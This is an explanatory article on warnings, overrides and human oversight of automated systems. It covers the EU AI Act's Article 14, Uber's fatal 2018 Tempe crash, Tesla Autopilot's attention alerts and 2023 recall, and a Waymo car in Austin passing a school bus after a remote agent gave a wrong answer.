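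Expiry is most useful for overrides that people make in advance and then forget. The pilot at Henley had lowered the battery threshold before his flight. If it had reset to 44 volts after each flight, he would have had to decide again with the camera attached. The same applies to disabled safety functions, such as the automatic braking that Uber switched off in its test cars. But if the default is wrong for most flights, people will soon renew the override by habit, and the expiry will add work without making them reconsider.

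Logging overrides cannot stop a bad one in progress. It helps only if somebody reads the log and can change something. The reviewer should also look at overrides that ended well and warnings that operators obeyed. Otherwise, only the unlucky operators have to explain their decisions. Frequent justified overrides of the same warning are a reason to correct the monitor, not to discipline the operators. Operators who expect punishment for every log entry may get around the warning without using the recorded override, such as by changing a threshold before takeoff.

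No good evidence from drones supports any of these measures. Making overrides expire and logging them are the easiest to justify because they take almost no time during an emergency. Requiring a typed reason or a second person's approval makes sense for a launch decision, when waiting usually causes a delay rather than a crash.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

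Under the article, these abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the required oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Not every operator therefore has an unlimited right to ignore a safety system. Stopping the system in a safe state is also different from ordering it to continue. For the drone, stopping could mean landing, while continuing could mean flying to the fourth tower.

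For certain systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the article requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products.

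Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the machines described here. The Act leaves cars, trains and certified drones to their own sectors' laws. It requires only that EU lawmakers take its high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. It also excludes purely military systems, such as Auto GCAS on a fighter jet. A simple geofence that follows rules written entirely by people may not count as AI under the Act.

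## Warnings and overrides in automated cars

In three US cases involving automated cars, none of the people in charge rejected a timely warning of the danger ahead. Accidents with automated cars often look like overrides at first, because a person was in charge and the machine detected something, but these cases show different ways this impression can be wrong. In Tempe, an employee sat behind the wheel of a test car that drove itself. In Mountain View, a customer was supposed to supervise his own car's steering and speed. In Austin, the car was empty, and a person in another state answered a query sent by the car.

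### Tempe: a second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

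| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and driving along the next lane |
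| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It predicted that she would stay where she was or follow her lane like ordinary traffic. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision.

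The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay for emergencies, which it defined as situations that required very hard or very sudden braking. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber accepted this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent, needless manoeuvres. Designers face the same trade-off when they set a warning threshold.

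The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if hard braking could make the impact less severe. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

The operator had looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it, so she was already watching the road when the alert sounded. The designers had delayed the warning until it was useless, so she had no timely warning to override.

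The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within those limits, it would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the same calculation gives about 23 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little. Correct tracking would have helped far more. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions, the car started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

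### The brakes Uber had switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled both whenever it was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the real car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. But even a less reliable system might have avoided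 the woman or reduced the speed at which the car hit her.

After the crash, Uber resolved the incompatibility by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

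### The case against the operator

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not used it for the last 19 minutes.

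The operator probably could have prevented the collision by watching the road. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes fully needs about 170 feet to stop. The woman was about 350 feet away when the software first detected her, and nothing blocked the operator's view.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The company had used two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. It recorded video of its operators but seldom checked the footage. In checks between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People who supervise a machine that seldom needs them tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency.

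In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The conviction is defensible as punishment for neglecting her only task, but it would be wrong to cite it as a case of someone ignoring an alarm. It may deter other operators from using their phones, but it does not make alerts come sooner. The investigators' findings on Uber are more useful for preventing another crash because they cover the delay, the disabled brakes and the missing second operator.

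### Mountain View: no alert in the last 15 minutes

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit the end of a concrete barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. He was using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for the last 19 minutes of the trip. Early in that period, it showed the driver two visual alerts to put his hands on the wheel, one of which was followed by an audible warning. The warnings went no further, so he evidently responded. In the last 15 minutes, he received no alerts, although the system repeatedly failed to detect his hands for more than 10 seconds at a time.

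About 6 seconds before the crash, Autopilot steered left into the paved triangle between the driver's lane and an exit lane. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a car ahead, so it began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The car hit the barrier's crash cushion, which an earlier collision had already flattened, at 71 mph. The separate collision warning did not sound and the automatic brakes did not engage, because Tesla had not designed them to detect such an obstacle. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, did not brake or steer.

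Reports that he had "ignored" warnings should therefore be read with care. The early alerts told him to keep his hands on the wheel and had stopped 15 minutes before the crash. The system that should have warned him about the barrier did not detect it.

The driver had overridden Autopilot before, probably in the same place. On 27 February and 19 March, the car steered left near the barrier, and he corrected it within 2 seconds. After the second incident, he told a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the barrier again. He therefore knew about this weakness of the software better than most drivers would, but that did not help him on the day of the crash because he was not watching the road.

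A hands-on-wheel alert could hardly have saved the driver, because the dangerous part of the trip lasted 6 seconds. At his speed and behind another car, Autopilot waited 3 minutes after last detecting his hands before it showed the first visual alert. A car at 65 mph covers more than 3 miles in that time.

### Escalating alerts and lockouts

If the driver did not respond to the first visual alert, Autopilot sounded a warning 15 seconds later and another 10 seconds after that. After 5 more seconds, it sounded a continuous chime, switched on the hazard lights and stopped the car in its lane. Three audible warnings within an hour locked the driver out of Autopilot until they switched the car off and on again.

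If a driver doesn't respond to warnings, they escalate to a lockout that disables the feature. Drivers who like the feature therefore have a reason to respond early. But the lockout depends on whether drivers respond to alerts, not whether they watch the road, so someone who reads messages and touches the wheel whenever the screen flashes will never trigger it.

Autopilot detected a driver's hands by the slight turning force, or torque, they put on the steering wheel. A driver who is watching the road with a light grip may produce too little torque and get a false alarm, while one who rests a heavy hand on the wheel while playing a game gets no alert. The NTSB concluded that torque is a poor substitute for measuring attention because driving depends mainly on sight. Cadillac's Super Cruise already used a camera to track the driver's head position.

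UN regulations that apply in Europe required a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a sound after 30, and Tesla said its European cars met these requirements. The United States had no rule setting a limit. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla shortened its intervals, so that at 90 mph the first alert came after 10 seconds. But a car at that speed travels a quarter of a mile in 10 seconds, and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found that most crash situations leave the driver less than 3 seconds to notice and react.

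Earlier alerts can help keep drivers attentive before any danger appears. A NHTSA study cited by the NTSB found that drivers paid more attention when prompted after 2 seconds of inattention rather than 7. Alerts that appealed to two senses, such as sight and sound, also worked better than those that appealed to one at getting drivers to take control after an unexpected lane change.

Tesla and the NTSB disagreed about how much the car should do if the driver stops supervising. Tesla argued that Autopilot was safe on many kinds of road as long as the driver remained attentive, and that the driver should decide where to use it. The NTSB replied that people are bad at watching a machine that usually works, so a design that depends on constant attention will predictably fail, and it asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. The evidence on attention favours the NTSB,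 since the system's safety depends on how drivers actually behave rather than on how Tesla says they should.

### The 2023 recall and its results

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. For the recall, Tesla issued a software update that added controls and alerts. According to Teslarati, the update also suspended drivers from using the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility for driving.

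Four months later, NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that part of the fix required the owner to opt in and was easy to reverse. The agency had also tested updated cars and, with the camera covered, could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

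The 20 crashes do not show that the update failed, because it may have prevented others and even a good update would not prevent every crash. The test with the covered camera is stronger evidence because it directly compared the warnings. But it examined only one situation, which a driver could create to avoid the alerts.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99%, as having received the update. This figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

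The best evidence on how drivers adapt comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. CBT News reports that they drove more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every 3 miles. They typically responded within about 3 seconds by briefly touching the wheel.

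Over the month, the drivers responded faster and fewer alerts escalated, so compliance improved by the usual measure. But the drivers also learned how long they could do other things before the next alert, and a quick touch on the wheel satisfied the sensor whether or not they had looked at the road. The study covered 14 drivers and one car model that relied only on wheel torque, so it cannot show how people adapt to camera monitoring.

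Lockouts are also hard to evaluate. In a survey described in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, about 40% of people who used Autopilot or Super Cruise said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some confused a temporary suspension with a lockout, so the true share who were locked out is probably lower. Drivers who don't know why the system switched off can't learn much from the experience. A message stating the reason and how long the lockout will last would be an easy improvement.

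Systems also differ widely in how fast they escalate. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that one system began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. A Nissan system gave visible and audible alerts about 6 seconds after the driver stopped paying attention and pulsed the brakes after about 21. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more capable successor to Autopilot, performed about as well as the Nissan system. Seven other systems did not combine two kinds of alert in the first 15 seconds.

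Alerts get drivers to touch the wheel, but more recent crash figures do not show whether they prevent crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes of Teslas with driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. This was the highest monthly total so far, but the total would also rise if more people used the software or drove farther with it. A useful comparison would need the number of miles driven with each version of the alerts on similar roads.

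### Austin: a stopped car and a wrong answer

The Waymo car in Austin had no driver to keep attentive. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, it approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on such a road, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

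According to the NTSB, three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle drove past before the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The answer had the same effect as an override, but the agent may not have intended one. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. The question was ambiguous because "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have shown which the agent believed, and the car could have compared each answer with its sensor data.

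Waymo says that its remote agents advise the car but do not drive it. It also says that the car does not rely on their input alone and remains in control at all times. A car that follows this rule should be able to reject a wrong answer, but the car in Austin accepted one. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not cover how the software weighed the answer against its own evidence, so it is unclear whether the car failed to recognise the signals or recognised them but gave the agent's answer more weight.

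When an agent's answer contradicts the car's own evidence, it should be checked again, even if the agent is fairly reliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that the signals are active in 80 of 100 stops like this one and that agents answer correctly 95% of the time. They will wrongly answer "No" in 4 of the 80 cases and correctly answer "No" in 19 of the other 20. Of the 23 "No" answers, 4 are wrong, so after a "No" there is still a 17% chance that children are getting on or off. If agents were right 99% of the time, the chance would be about 4%.

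The car could have made several checks before moving:

- whether its cameras still showed flashing red lights or an extended arm
- whether the bus had moved or was still standing in the same place
- whether a second agent, who did not know the first answer, agreed

The easiest check would have been to look again. The car and the agent could both have misread a single picture, because of glare for instance, but a stop arm is usually visible in some of the pictures taken over the next few seconds. The other cars were poor evidence that it was safe to go, because their drivers may have been breaking the law, as five human drivers did here.

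Waiting would also have caused little inconvenience, since the car was empty and a bus seldom stops for long. Requiring the stop arms to retract before the car moves would have prevented this error with a short delay, although a car that wrongly detected an extended arm would need another way to resume driving.

### The other school bus incidents

Waymo gave a cause other than the wrong answer for a series of incidents in autumn 2025 in which other cars in its fleet passed school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that the company had programmed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software change that August, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and installed new software on all affected cars by 17 November.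 It did not mention remote agents in its account.

The agent gave the wrong answer almost two months after that update. Even a car with perfect school bus software could have passed the bus if it accepted the agent's answer, so a software fix and better rules for human advice address different risks.

The update may not have solved the software problem either. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The query does not establish a defect, and there is no evidence that human advice caused most of these incidents.

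Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close in summer and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board had not yet determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings in March 2026.

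### Giving advice and driving from a distance

Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes. A delay in a remote adviser's response usually only makes the trip longer, since the car can wait and its software still does the driving. A remote driver's delay adds to the stopping distance. If the remote driver sees an event half a second late, the car travels 2 metres at 9 mph and 10 metres at 45 mph before that person can begin to react.

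Remote driving can be dangerous even at low speed. Tesla has reported at least two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving one of its robotaxis at less than 10 mph. One car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence, and the other hit a barricade at a construction site. A delay of a few tenths of a second matters little at that speed, so the operators' view or judgement may have been the bigger problem. A crash rate cannot be calculated without the number of remote manoeuvres, and two crashes cannot show whether the cars would have done better on their own.

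Advising a car is safer in principle than driving it remotely, but only if the software checks the advice and so has a chance to catch a person's mistake, as it should have done in Austin. A remote driver's mistake moves the car directly unless a separate system stops it. If a car follows every answer it is given, the adviser has nearly as much power as a remote driver, with less information about what the car will do next.

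Companies have good reasons to use human help. A driverless car will sometimes meet a situation that its software handles badly, such as a police officer's improvised hand signals or a blocked street. Without help, the car may block traffic or an ambulance until somebody arrives to move it. A person can often resolve the problem in seconds, and one person can help many cars because each needs help only occasionally. Requesting help in an uncertain situation is also safer than guessing, as long as the answers are good.

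Critics doubt that there will always be enough people to answer the cars' requests. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough on an ordinary day, when requests arrive at different times, but not when all the cars send them at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars sent a burst of requests for confirmation. The company acknowledged that a backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion, although its cars also crossed thousands of dark junctions successfully.

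A long queue can make answers worse as well as slower, because agents may feel pressure to clear each question quickly. There is no evidence that this happened with the school bus. Hiring more agents would shorten the queue, but they would still see only what the car sends them. A person standing in the street can hear the children or look behind the bus, while an agent in another state may have only a few seconds of video and may not know the local rules.

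Koopman asks more broadly when a company should stop driving somewhere until it has fixed a known problem. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo's cars passed school buses illegally perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did. Waymo maintains that its cars did better than people. Staying away would have removed the risk from both bad software and wrong answers, but some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who also crash.

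Waymo could have chosen something between suspending its service and changing nothing. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using the online maps that show where school buses are. With the maps, the cars could have avoided those streets for an hour or two each school day. That would have inconvenienced some passengers, but no remote agent would have had to judge from a screen whether a bus was still loading children.
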